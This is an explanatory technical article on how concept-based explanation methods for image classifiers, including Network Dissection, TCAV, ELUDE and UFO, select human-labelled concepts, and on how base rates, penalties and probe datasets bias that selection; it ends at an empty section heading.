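# Which human-labelled concepts explanation methods select in neural networks, and what biases the selection

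## What does it mean for an explanation method to select a concept?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "golf course". The network computes layers of numbers between the pixels and the answer, but a person who inspects them learns little about why it answered as it did. Concept-based explanation methods describe the network in ordinary words, using a vocabulary of concepts, which are objects, parts, colours, textures, scenes and other properties that people have named and marked in images. The larger vocabularies hold more than a thousand concepts, far more than anyone can read in one explanation, so a method has to select concepts, either by keeping some and dropping the rest or by ranking them so that only the top few count.

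Which concepts a method selects depends partly on the network, but also on the labelled images the researcher supplies and on how the method scores a match. Most of the direct evidence comes from one group at Princeton University, which worked in 2022 and 2023 with small convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with banks of learned filters).

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example explanation for a photo that a scene classifier labelled "bedroom". The explanation is a weighted sum of 37 concepts, 14 with positive weights and 23 with negative weights. It begins with +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee table, +1.3 sky, −1.3 sofa and −1.0 drinking glass, and ends with −0.1 flower.

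A person uses the formula by noting which concepts are in a photo and adding up their weights. For example, a photo of a hotel room might show a bed (+4.2), a windowpane (+0.8), a ceiling (+0.2), a carpet (+0.2), a curtain (−0.3), a wall (−0.3), a chair (−0.8) and a television (−0.9). Its score would be 3.1. Removing the bed would lower the score to −1.1, and replacing the bed with a sofa and a coffee table would lower it to −3.9.

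A score like 3.1 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other categories. That comparison also requires a constant in each formula, which the printed bedroom formula omits. The formulas in Ramaswamy and colleagues' instructions for their user study include this constant. Their formula for "golf course" ends in +3.71 and gives a score of 3.78 to a photo with a building, sky, a person and a road. Their formula for "street" gives the same photo 5.83, so the explanation predicts that the network will classify the photo as "street".

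The weights come from sparse logistic regression. The researcher runs the network on a set of labelled images and records its answers. Each image also has a concept label A_j for every concept j, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The regression then looks for weights w_j and a constant b such that

P(network answers "bedroom") = σ(b + Σ_j w_j A_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ_j |w_j|. Every unit of weight costs λ, so a concept whose label improves the prediction by too little gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. Selection in this method is the set of weights that survive the penalty, and a larger λ generally leaves fewer of them. The pixels of the image never enter the regression.

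Sky is a strange entry in that list because its positive weight for "bedroom" is as large as the negative weight for sofa. Many of the bedrooms may have had a view of the sky, or the weight on sky may correct for the weight on another concept. We can't tell from the formula alone.

### The labelled images

A probe dataset is the set of concept-labelled images that a researcher uses to compute an explanation. It usually differs from the network's training data because few training sets have concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues remark that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by whether labels were available. They explain a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. These kinds of scene are the network's target classes, the outputs that an explanation is meant to account for.

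The most common probe dataset is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged several older collections to make it, as they describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. It has 1,197 concepts. Objects (584) and scenes (468) are the largest groups, followed by parts, textures, materials and eleven colours. The group counts add up to more than the total, so some names apparently belong to more than one group. Most concepts have masks that mark which pixels show them, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found masks for only 682 of the 1,189 Broden concepts they worked with.

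In the merged dataset, an image from the texture collection has no object labels, even though it may show objects. Zhou and colleagues therefore score a concept only on images that have at least one label from that concept's category.

ADE20k and Pascal are two of the datasets inside Broden, and researchers also use them separately. In the version Ramaswamy and colleagues used, ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103, both with labels for objects and parts.

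Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The raw attribute labels are noisy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The cleaned labels describe the species more than the photograph, so a crow whose wings are out of sight is still labelled as black-winged.

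### Two maps, and a choice between them

Most of the methods share a skeleton, which Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, set out formally. Split the network in two. The lower part turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the upper part turns the features into outputs. An explanation replaces the upper part with something that a person can read. One map, h_conc, goes from features to concepts, and another, h_pred, goes from concepts to outputs. Between them sits a selection S that lets K of the C available concepts through:

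output ≈ h_pred( S( h_conc( f(x) ) ) ).

Both maps are usually linear, meaning they compute weighted sums. h_conc produces a number for each concept, called a learned concept score. Some methods skip h_conc and feed the human labels into h_pred, as the bedroom regression does. ELUDE, an earlier method from the same group, also fits a sparse regression on the labels. Other methods use only h_conc and don't model the output.

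Network Dissection names single neurons. A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a coarse map of activations over the image. Zhou and colleagues enlarge that map to the size of the concept masks and keep only the regions where the activation exceeds a threshold, which they set for each neuron so that 0.5 per cent of its activations across the whole probe dataset, Broden, lie above it. They then compare those regions with each concept's mask using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Each neuron therefore gets at most one name, even when several concepts exceed 0.04. The match can be loose. In the scene classifier that Ramaswamy and colleagues study in *UFO*, even the best-matched neuron, a "car" neuron, has an IoU of 0.22. A neuron that responds to something Broden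 has no label for will get either a poor name or none.

Fong and Vedaldi objected that networks seldom represent a concept in a single neuron. For each concept, their method, Net2Vec, learns weights over all the filters in a layer, either to outline the concept in an image or to tell whether it is present. On average, these weighted combinations perform better than the best single filter, by a factor of up to four for some colours. The weights give every concept its own direction in feature space, so selection happens only afterwards, when an analyst ranks the concepts by how well their directions perform and reports the top ones.

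Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) also assigns directions to concepts, but the user proposes the candidates. In the standard example, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". She collects pictures of striped things (some of the experiments used only 30 images for a concept) and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their features apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, v. For each zebra image she computes the derivative of the zebra output along v, which measures how fast the output rises when the features move slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive. Because any random set of pictures also yields some direction, Kim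 and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. Concepts are therefore selected twice before any ranking, first when the user proposes them and again by the significance test.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that Interpretable Basis Decomposition obtains its concept vectors by much the same recipe as TCAV and differs in what it does with them. It works at the last step of the network, where each target class k has a weight vector w_k and the class score is the product of w_k with the features. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, rewrite that vector as a sum of concept vectors,

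w_k = s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n + r,

with 660 object and part concepts from Broden to choose from. The leftover r is the residual, the portion that no chosen concept accounts for. The choice is greedy: the procedure adds whichever concept shrinks the residual most, then repeats. For one image of a living room the result was wall 24.8 per cent, sofa 9.3 per cent, table 6.25 per cent and a few smaller items, with 40.2 per cent left in the residual.

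Zhou and colleagues allow only positive coefficients because, they argue, people find the negation of a concept harder to understand. This rule alone would prevent a decomposition from using coffee table, which has the second-largest weight in the bedroom formula, or any of the other 22 negative concepts as evidence against "bedroom".

In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, people choose the concepts before the network is trained. A middle layer has exactly one neuron for each concept on a list. These neurons are trained to match the concept labels, and the final answer depends only on them. For knee X-rays, the list had ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. For CUB, it had 112 attributes, which according to Ramaswamy and colleagues were those predominantly present in at least ten species. This rule removed the rarer attributes before training, so the learned weights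 can rank only the 112 that remained. The early models also needed a concept label on every training image. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how models that link images with text, chiefly CLIP, have since removed that requirement. Anyone who builds a bottleneck from human-specified concepts still has to choose the list before fitting the weights.

### Properties that can tilt the choice

Concepts differ in ways that have nothing to do with how the network works, and some of these differences can make a concept easier to select. The base rate is the share of probe images that contain the concept. Segmentation size is the share of an image that the concept's mask covers, averaged over the images that contain the concept. Pixel share is the share of all pixels in the probe dataset that the concept covers, which equals the base rate times the segmentation size if all images are the same size. Learnability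 is how well a simple classifier can predict the concept from a network's features. It is usually measured by normalised average precision, an accuracy score recomputed as if all concepts were equally common.

The figures below are invented, for a probe dataset of equal-sized images.

| Concept | Base rate | Segmentation size | Pixel share | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 80% | 25% | 20% | 45% |
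| light switch | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3% |
| swimming pool | 0.5% | 40% | 0.2% | 60% |
| mirror | 20% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

Light switches and swimming pools cover the same share of pixels, but light switches are tiny and appear in two out of five images, while swimming pools fill much of the few images that contain them. Mirrors are fairly large and common but can still be hard to learn, because their appearance depends on what is in front of them.

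A concept's base rate depends on the dataset, and its learnability depends on both the dataset and the network that supplies the features. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images, a factor of 24. The rates for chairs are much closer, at 13.5 and 16.7 per cent. Frequency also varies widely between concepts within Broden, where the average scene concept has 38 sample images and the average colour has 59,250.

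### Correlated, readable, used

When an explanation lists "bed" under "bedroom", a reader may take it to mean any of three things. The label "bed" may correlate with the answer "bedroom" across the probe images. The presence of a bed may be readable from the network's features. Or the network may use the bed, meaning that its answer would change if only its internal representation of a bed changed. Most people who ask for an explanation want to know what the network uses, but the methods mostly measure correlation or readability.

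The bedroom regression shows only correlation. Suppose a network responds to beds and ignores bedside tables. Because the tables stand next to beds, their labels will still correlate with the network's answer. If the probe dataset had no labels for beds, the regression would probably select the tables and give them a large weight. Sky may have entered the bedroom formula in a similar way.

Readability is a stricter test in one respect, because it uses the network's internal features. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A network can hardly base its answer on information that its features do not contain, although a simple classifier may miss information that is encoded in a more complex way. But features can also contain information that does not affect the answer. Koh and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison, in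 which linear classifiers trained on the features of ordinary networks had an average error of 9 per cent on the bird attributes, against 3 per cent for a bottleneck model. They argue that even a perfect classifier would not show how to change one concept in the features without changing others, which makes it hard to test whether that concept affects the answer.

Of the methods for trained networks, TCAV comes closest to measuring whether the network uses a concept, because its derivative measures how the output responds. Kim and colleagues class it as a perturbation method for that reason. Koh and colleagues' objection still applies, because a positive derivative shows only that the output is sensitive to a direction. Whether that direction represents stripes alone, or stripes along with grassland and four legs, depends on the pictures the user collected.

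You can test directly whether a bottleneck model uses a concept by overwriting the number in its slot, such as "bone spur", and seeing whether the X-ray grade changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted findings with the true values, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. It is less clear whether the slot holds the concept it is named after. A model can depend entirely on a number called "wing colour" that doesn't come from the wing. In a version of the X-ray model trained with little emphasis on the concept labels, putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse, which is hard to explain if the slots had held only the named findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concept predictions of bottleneck models back to the input image and found that they did not correspond to anything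 meaningful there.

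## How does the selection change with what the explanation is asked to do?

Researchers differ in whether they want an explanation to reproduce every output of the network or only the final answer, and in whether they build it from human labels or learned concept scores. Measuring how much these choices matter requires holding the network and the images fixed and varying only the task. UFO, the Princeton group's March 2023 preprint that set out the two-map skeleton, does this, and it is the most direct measurement so far of which concepts an explanation selects. Ramaswamy (2024) still listed it as a preprint in a curriculum vitae from that December.

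The selection changed a great deal with the task. Two explanations of the same class in the same network, produced for different tasks, typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts. Part of that disagreement probably comes from the design of the comparison.

### One objective, six settings

UFO fits both maps, from features to concepts and from concepts to outputs, by minimising a single quantity,

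λ₁ L_mimic + λ₂ L_align,

while the selection S lets only K concepts through. L_mimic measures how far the explanation's outputs are from the network's. In one of its versions it is

L_mimic = Σ_x ‖ g(f(x)) − h_pred( S( h_conc( f(x) ) ) ) ‖²,

where g is the upper part of the network. L_align measures how far the learned concept scores are from the human labels:

L_align = Σ_j Σ_x CE( A_j(x), h_conc(f(x))_j ).

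Here A_j(x) is the concept label, as in the bedroom regression, and CE is cross-entropy, a loss that grows as a score more strongly indicates the wrong label.

The six settings come from two choices. One is what h_pred receives for each concept: the human label, a probability between 0 and 1, or the raw score from which the logistic function computes that probability. Raw scores preserve differences between inputs that are lost in the labels and mostly lost in the probabilities. For example, suppose two photos contain no lamp, and the lamp classifier gives them raw scores of −3 and −6. Both photos have the label 0, and their probabilities are nearly the same, at 0.047 and 0.002. But their raw scores are 3 apart, which is as far as −3 is from 0, the score for a probability of 0.5.

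The researchers define labels as "most understandable", probabilities as "somewhat understandable" and raw scores as "least understandable", but their experiments did not test this ranking on readers. The ranking is plausible, since anyone can check whether a photo shows a lamp and few people could say what a lamp score of −6 means.

The other choice is how much of the network's output the explanation has to match. If a network gives a photo 55 per cent for "bedroom", 40 per cent for "hotel room" and 5 per cent for everything else, an explanation that must match all outputs has to reproduce the near-tie, so it needs concepts that indicate how much the room looks like a hotel. An explanation that must match only the predicted class only has to rank "bedroom" first. The researchers call the first version "somewhat faithful" and the second "least faithful". None of the six settings counts as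 "most faithful", and none tests whether the network itself uses the selected concepts.

Most existing methods fit into this scheme. ELUDE, like the bedroom regression, works from labels and matches only the predicted class. Interpretable Basis Decomposition works from probabilities and matches all outputs. The early concept bottleneck models pass raw scores to the final layer and match all outputs, with no limit on the number of concepts. The researchers set λ₁ to zero for Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV, which do not model the output, though this leaves out TCAV's derivative step.

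When h_pred takes human labels directly as input, L_mimic no longer depends on the map from features to concepts, and the alignment term can't affect which concepts the explanation selects. If h_pred takes probabilities or raw scores instead, both terms depend on the same numbers, so training can make a "lamp" score track lamps less closely if that improves the output match.

### The experiment

The network was a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, trained on Places365. The researchers explained it at three levels of detail. For two classes (indoor and outdoor) and for 16 groups of scenes, such as "home/hotel", they replaced the final layer and retrained it. For the full 365 classes, they kept the original layer but explained only the 20 classes with the most images in the probe dataset. The three "models" in the results are therefore one network with three final layers, so agreement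 among them is little evidence about other networks.

The researchers used ADE20k as the probe dataset. They used 11,839 of its images to fit the explanations, 3,947 to choose settings such as λ₂, and 3,947 to measure the output match. Before any method selected concepts, they dropped every concept that appeared in fewer than 20 of the fitting images, a base rate of about 0.17 per cent. This removed about three quarters of the vocabulary, leaving 309 of 1,197 concepts.

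They then removed correlated concepts from the 309 and set the concept limit, K, to 16 for the two-class model and 32 for the others. Both steps follow the group's earlier paper, *Overlooked Factors*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They enforced the limit with a penalty that shrinks the weakest concepts' weights to zero for all classes at once, so all 20 scene classes had to share the same 32 concepts.

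To balance the two terms, the researchers fixed λ₁ at 1 and tried six values of λ₂, from 1 down to 0.005. They kept the value that made the explanation best match the network's output on the validation images. Because this criterion depends only on output match, it would favour a low λ₂ whenever that improved the match, even if the scores then tracked their concepts poorly.

### Which concepts came out on top

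To compare the explanations, the researchers ranked the concepts for each class by the absolute value of their weights in h_pred. The top three for "bedroom" and "kitchen" were as follows.

| Class | Outputs to match | From labels | From probabilities | From raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | all | bed, building, pillow | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | wardrobe, pitcher, flag |
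| bedroom | predicted class only | cap, buffet, saucepan | counter, food, refrigerator | clock, lamp, wardrobe |
| kitchen | all | work surface, bed, building | grandstand, backpack, faucet | pitcher, CRT screen, faucet |
| kitchen | predicted class only | bed, loudspeaker, post | loudspeaker, sand, refrigerator | cabinet, refrigerator, windowpane |

The ranking ignores the sign of the weight, which explains some of the stranger entries. "Building" has a negative weight for "bedroom", and "bed" is presumably evidence against "kitchen". Even so, two people who each saw only one cell of this table, and not the same one, would form very different ideas of the network. The 18 places in the bedroom rows hold 16 different concepts, and only "counter" and "wardrobe" appear twice.

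Across all classes, the researchers counted how many of the ten most heavily weighted concepts each pair of settings shared. The median was 1 for both the 20 scene classes and the 16 groups, and 2 for the indoor–outdoor model.

A median of 1 or 2 shared concepts is in the range that random picking could produce, depending on how many concepts survived the pruning. If two explanations each picked ten concepts at random from a common pool of N, they would share 100/N on average. With all 309 concepts in the pool, this is 0.3. Pruning made the pools smaller, but the pool for the label-based explanations held at least 40 concepts, since their example lists name 40 different ones. With exactly 40 in the pool, the average would be 2.5.

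It would also help to know how closely two runs of the same setting agree when they use different samples of images. The reported overlaps compare only different settings, so they cannot separate the effect of the task from ordinary instability. A comparison with ELUDE gives a reason to suspect instability. The researchers adapted UFO's nearest setting (labels, predicted class only) to choose eight concepts separately for each group of scenes, as ELUDE does for each class. The two methods agreed well for groups that are common in ADE20k and less well for rare ones. Their tasks were almost the same in both cases, so the disagreement on rare groups more likely comes from a shortage of examples.

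Ranking concepts by weight adds some noise to the selection, because a weight depends on the units of its input. If the probability of a footbridge never rises above 0.05 in the probe images, a weight of 10 can move the output by at most 0.5, while a weight of 1 on a human label can move it by 1. Unless the researcher first puts all inputs on one scale, ranking by weight favours concepts whose scores hardly vary. This may be why "footbridge" has one of the three largest weights for "bedroom".

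Cross-entropy can inflate weights in a similar way. Suppose the network never answers "bedroom" for an image that contains a saucepan. An explanation that must match only the predicted class can keep lowering its loss by making the weight on saucepan more negative, without limit. Squared error, which the researchers used for matching all outputs, is lowest at a finite weight. This difference may explain why cap, buffet and saucepan replaced bed and pillow when the task changed from matching all outputs to matching the predicted class.

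### What kind of concepts each setting prefers

The researchers also compared the selected concepts by base rate, segmentation size and learnability. They measured learnability by normalised average precision and by the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it). Label-based explanations generally selected concepts that were more frequent, larger and more learnable than those selected from probabilities or raw scores.

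When explanations had to match all outputs, those based on probabilities selected more frequent, larger and more learnable concepts than those based on raw scores. This difference did not always hold when explanations had to match only the predicted class. The researchers present all these results as plots, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

They offer an explanation for each property. A rare label is almost always 0 and so carries little information, while a learned score varies from image to image even when the concept is rare. Large concepts are easier for a network to learn. A learned score may also contain information beyond its own concept, possibly about things nobody has labelled, which could make a poorly learned concept useful. The experiment did not vary these properties one at a time, and large concepts tend to be learnable as well, so it is hard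 to tell which property drives the selection.

### Different candidates for each setting

The main weakness of the comparison is that the three kinds of explanation used three different lists of concepts. The researchers considered the concepts one by one and kept each only if its correlation with every concept already kept was below the 90th percentile of all pairwise correlations. They found that correlations between human labels were very different from correlations between learned scores, so they pruned separately for labels, probabilities and raw scores.

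An explanation can select only the concepts on its list. The six settings form 15 pairs, and in 12 of them the two explanations use different encodings and therefore different lists. The lists must therefore have caused some of the low overlap before any explanation was fitted.

"Bed" looks like a case of this. In the researchers' examples for five scene classes and 13 scene groups, it ranks in the top three in nine of the 36 label-based lists. It appears in none of the 72 lists based on probabilities or raw scores, even those for "bedroom". It is hard to believe that the learned bed score was of no use for recognising bedrooms, so some correlated concept had probably pushed it out of the pool.

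A label-based list for "bedroom" includes both bed and pillow, and one for outdoor transport includes road, sky and building. One would expect the pruning rule to separate concepts that occur together like these, so it may have been looser in practice than its description suggests.

Did the separate pools also create the preference of label-based explanations for frequent concepts? The arithmetic of correlation suggests the opposite, if anything. For two yes-or-no labels with base rates p and q, where p is the smaller, the largest possible correlation is

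√( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

A concept in 0.5 per cent of images can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.07 with a concept in half of them, even if the rare concept never occurs without the common one. Learned scores have no such limit. Pruning by labels probably spared more rare concepts for this reason, but the label-based explanations still preferred frequent ones. The order in which the procedure visited the concepts also matters. A firm answer would require running all six settings on the same list, or comparing each selection with the pool it came from.

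Three of the 15 pairs avoid the problem because they keep the encoding and change only which outputs the explanation has to match. For the five scene classes with printed examples, these pairs give 15 comparisons between two top-three lists. The two lists share one concept in eight comparisons and none in the other seven. This is the study's best evidence that the task alone changes the selection, though five scenes are a small sample and run-to-run instability may explain some of the difference too.

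The comparison with Network Dissection shows the same sensitivity for single neurons. The researchers matched neurons to concepts using normalised average precision on a 7 × 7 grid instead of IoU. Eight of the ten neurons with the highest IoU kept their labels. One changed from "skyscraper" to "water tower", and one of the two "car" neurons changed to "saddle", which scored 99.0 per cent against 96.1 for car. The other car neuron kept its label because car scored 0.4 points higher than saddle.

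### Is there a trade-off?

The paper concludes that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand. The evidence is the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's, where lower means a closer match.

| Concepts given as | 2 classes, all outputs | 2 classes, predicted class only | 16 groups, all outputs | 16 groups, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
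| labels | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| raw scores | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

The figures fall from top to bottom only for the 16 groups with all outputs, so the trade-off is not consistent. In the two-class model with the predicted class only, raw scores gave the worst match of the three. Matching all outputs brought explanations closer to the network, as expected, in every case but one. With probabilities in the two-class model, explanations were closer when they had to match only the predicted class (5.00 against 6.79).

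Raw scores did better than both alternatives in the two-class and 16-group models when the explanation had to match all outputs. For the 20 scene classes, the distance was 2.20 with raw scores and 4.12 with labels. With the predicted class only, it was 23.80 with raw scores and 60.43 with labels.

The high figures for predicted-class explanations are partly a result of the measure. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.4) apart, so these distances must be on another scale, perhaps that of the network's raw outputs. On that scale, an explanation can name the class the network predicts for every image and still be far from the network's outputs, because its task doesn't require it to match their size. A fairer measure for these explanations would be the share of images on which they agree with the network.

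Part of the advantage of raw scores follows from algebra. The last step of a ResNet18 computes each class output, before conversion to probabilities, as a weighted sum of the features. An explanation from raw scores also uses weighted sums, first from the features to K scores and then from those scores to the outputs. If K is at least the number of outputs, these two steps can reproduce the network's last step exactly, whatever the scores are named. All three models met this condition, with 16 scores for 2 outputs and 32 scores for 16 or 20. Only the alignment term keeps the scores near their labels. With raw scores, a close match to the network's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts explain those outputs.

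The researchers recommend raw scores and all outputs for someone debugging a network, but labels and only the predicted class for a lay reader. The debugging advice is questionable if the scores may contain more than their names suggest, because someone tracing an error needs to know what each score stands for.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) take the trade-off for granted, writing that simplifications made for interpretability "inevitably reduce faithfulness". They mean faithfulness to the network's internal computation, a stricter standard than output match. They also examine unsupervised methods, which derive concepts from the network without a labelled vocabulary. Their work therefore does not test UFO's findings about which labelled concepts an explanation selects.

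## Why are frequent concepts selected more often?

In the UFO experiments, explanations built from human labels selected frequent concepts more often, which Ramaswamy and colleagues attributed to the amount of information in the labels. Arithmetic on yes-or-no labels supports this explanation and shows how large the effect can be.

### How much a rare label can contribute

The entropy of a label is the most information it can carry on average. For a concept with base rate p, it is

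H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The dog label has an entropy of about 0.53 bits in Pascal (base rate 12 per cent) and 0.045 bits in ADE20k (0.5 per cent). It can't reveal more than that about the network's answers, however strongly the network responds to dogs.

Entropy only sets a ceiling. Whether a sparse regression selects a concept depends on the covariance between the concept label A and the network's answer. Let Y be 1 when the network answers with the target class and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives that answer for a share r₁ of the images with the concept and a share r₀ of the images without it. The average of A × Y is then p r₁, and the average of Y is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀, so

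Cov(A, Y) = p r₁ − p [p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀] = p(1 − p) d,

where d = r₁ − r₀. For the same d, the covariance is 0.106 d at Pascal's rate for dogs and 0.005 d at ADE20k's, a factor of about 21.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a base rate of 50 per cent and falls equally on either side, so a concept that appears in 99 per cent of images is at the same disadvantage as one that appears in 1 per cent. In practice this favours frequent concepts, because most concepts have base rates far below 50 per cent. Three quarters of the Broden vocabulary fell below even UFO's cut-off of about 0.17 per cent.

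### Why the penalty drops rare concepts first

Start the bedroom regression with every weight at zero and the constant set to the average rate of "bedroom" answers. Moving one concept's weight away from zero in the helpful direction lowers the average prediction error at a rate of |Cov(A, Y)| per unit of weight. The penalty rises by λ per unit. The concept therefore gets a weight only if

p(1 − p) |d| > λ.

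The penalty per unit of weight is the same for every concept, but a unit of weight on a rare concept improves the prediction for only a few images. As λ rises, the rare concept is therefore dropped first. Once other concepts are in the formula, the same condition applies to the part of Y they have not yet predicted.

Rescaling the label columns changes how large d must be for a concept to be selected. A common choice is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The condition then becomes √(p(1 − p)) |d| > λ. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), instead gives |d| > λ, which does not depend on the base rate. The table sets λ in each case so that a concept in 12 per cent of images needs a d of 0.10.

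| Scaling of the labels | d needed at a base rate of 12% | d needed at a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 2.12 |
| divide by standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| divide by variance | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so without scaling, the rare concept can't enter this formula on its own. Standardising reduces its disadvantage from a factor of 21 to 4.6, which is still large.

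Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derived the same dependence for linear regression with an L1 penalty. Their theory assumes uncorrelated features, but they also ran simulations with correlated ones. In one of these, 20 of 1,000 binary features had the same true effect and base rates rising from 50 to 99 per cent. Without scaling, the estimate for the feature at 99 per cent was always zero. Correlation between the features did not seem to change the bias.

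Dividing by the variance has a cost, because it magnifies the noise in rare columns along with the signal. With v = p(1 − p), Larsson and Wallin give the probability that the regression selects a feature with true effect β as

Φ( (βn√v − λv^(δ−½)) / (σ√n) ) + Φ( (−βn√v − λv^(δ−½)) / (σ√n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n the number of images, σ the noise level and λ the penalty on the summed error. The exponent δ (unrelated to d) is 0 for no scaling, ½ for standardising and 1 for dividing by the variance. Take UFO's 11,839 fitting images, a noise level of 0.3 and a penalty set as in the table. A useless concept (β = 0) that appears in 20 images then has a 14 per cent chance of selection under variance scaling, and practically none after standardising. With hundreds of rare concepts in the vocabulary, that would put a good deal of rubbish into an explanation.

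Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained the regression in *ELUDE* directly on the 0/1 labels, which corresponds to the top row of the table. They say that the penalty made the explanation of the 365-class network focus on common concepts, such as floor and sky.

A comparison of ELUDE with Interpretable Basis Decomposition fits this. Both methods chose from the same 660 concepts. For "embassy", Interpretable Basis Decomposition listed streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque and slats, while ELUDE listed building, stairway, box, board, hedge and floor. Interpretable Basis Decomposition works on concept vectors, so once the vectors exist, a concept's frequency doesn't directly affect whether it is chosen. However, ELUDE also differs in allowing negative weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

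### Concepts that never reach the regression

Most methods discard the rarest concepts before fitting. Interpretable Basis Decomposition requires at least 10 example images per concept. *Overlooked Factors* required more than 10 when measuring learnability, and UFO required 20. ELUDE's threshold for its main scene experiments was much higher, at 150 of the 11,839 fitting images (1.3 per cent), and only 112 objects and parts passed it.

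A cut-off has a sound statistical basis. If a concept appears in 10 images, the estimated share of them that the network calls "bedroom" has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. With 150 images, the standard error is at most 4 points. But the threshold also determines which concepts an explanation can contain. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, dogs would appear in about 59 of the fitting images, enough for UFO's threshold but too few for ELUDE's. Their absence from an ELUDE explanation would therefore not show whether the network responds to dogs.

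The penalty also sets a minimum number of images in which a concept must appear to be selected. ELUDE used scikit-learn, which minimises Σ|w_j| + C × (total prediction error), so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Each unit of weight on a concept adds 1 to the first term and lowers the prediction error by at most 1 per image, only on images that contain the concept. If m images contain it, the second term falls by at most C × m per unit of weight, so the concept can get a weight only if it appears in more than 1/C images.

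Ramaswamy and colleagues used C = 0.01 for the network with 16 scene groups and C = 0.1 for the one with 365 classes. To be selected, a concept must therefore appear in at least 100 images for the first network and 10 for the second, regardless of the formula's other terms. The actual minimums are far higher, because these figures assume that the explanation was completely wrong about every image with the concept.

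### Rare target classes

The frequency of the target class matters as well. Let q be the share of probe images that the network assigns to a class, and a the share of those images that contain the concept. The covariance can then also be written as

Cov(A, Y) = q (a − p).

With ELUDE's settings for the 16 groups, the covariance must exceed about 0.0084. For a group that receives 20 per cent of the images, the concept's frequency inside the group must differ from its overall frequency by only 4 percentage points, but for a group with 2 per cent of the images, the difference must be 42 points. A concept can reach a 42-point gap by being present in much of the group, or by being absent from the group and very common elsewhere. Only concepts like sky, wall and floor are common enough to reach it the second way.

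ELUDE's results look similar. For some of the groups, the table lists the share of the network's answers that the label-only explanation recovered and the most heavily weighted concepts.

| Scene group | Concepts with the largest weights | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| home/hotel | bed, sky, sink, person, tree | 99.0% |
| commercial buildings and towns | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk | 93.5% |
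| water, ice and snow | wall, building, floor, mountain, road | 60.6% |
| workplace | sky, tree, bed, building | 14.2% |
| indoor sports and leisure | sky | 0.0% |
| indoor cultural | sky, tree | 0.0% |
| industrial and construction | floor, wall | 0.0% |

Seven of the 16 groups scored 0.0 per cent. For indoor sports and leisure, sky was the only concept left, and its presence lowers the group's score. A group with only negative weights can never score above its constant, which is low for a rare group, so a common group will nearly always score higher. The explanation as a whole recovered 46.2 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 78.0 per cent for a linear layer trained on the network's features instead of the labels.

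Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest the imbalance of ADE20k as "one potential explanation" and also point to the availability of relevant concepts. The two are hard to separate, because a concept specific to a rare kind of scene is itself rare and may fall below the 150-image threshold. The 99.0 per cent for home/hotel may also overstate how well the explanation works. If it predicts "home/hotel" for almost any indoor photo, it will recover nearly all the true cases and miss the other indoor groups, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

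When the task was only to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) recovered 95.7 per cent of the answers, compared with 97.7 per cent from the features. The preference for frequent concepts did little harm in this task because the concepts that separate the two classes are frequent.

### One network, two probe datasets

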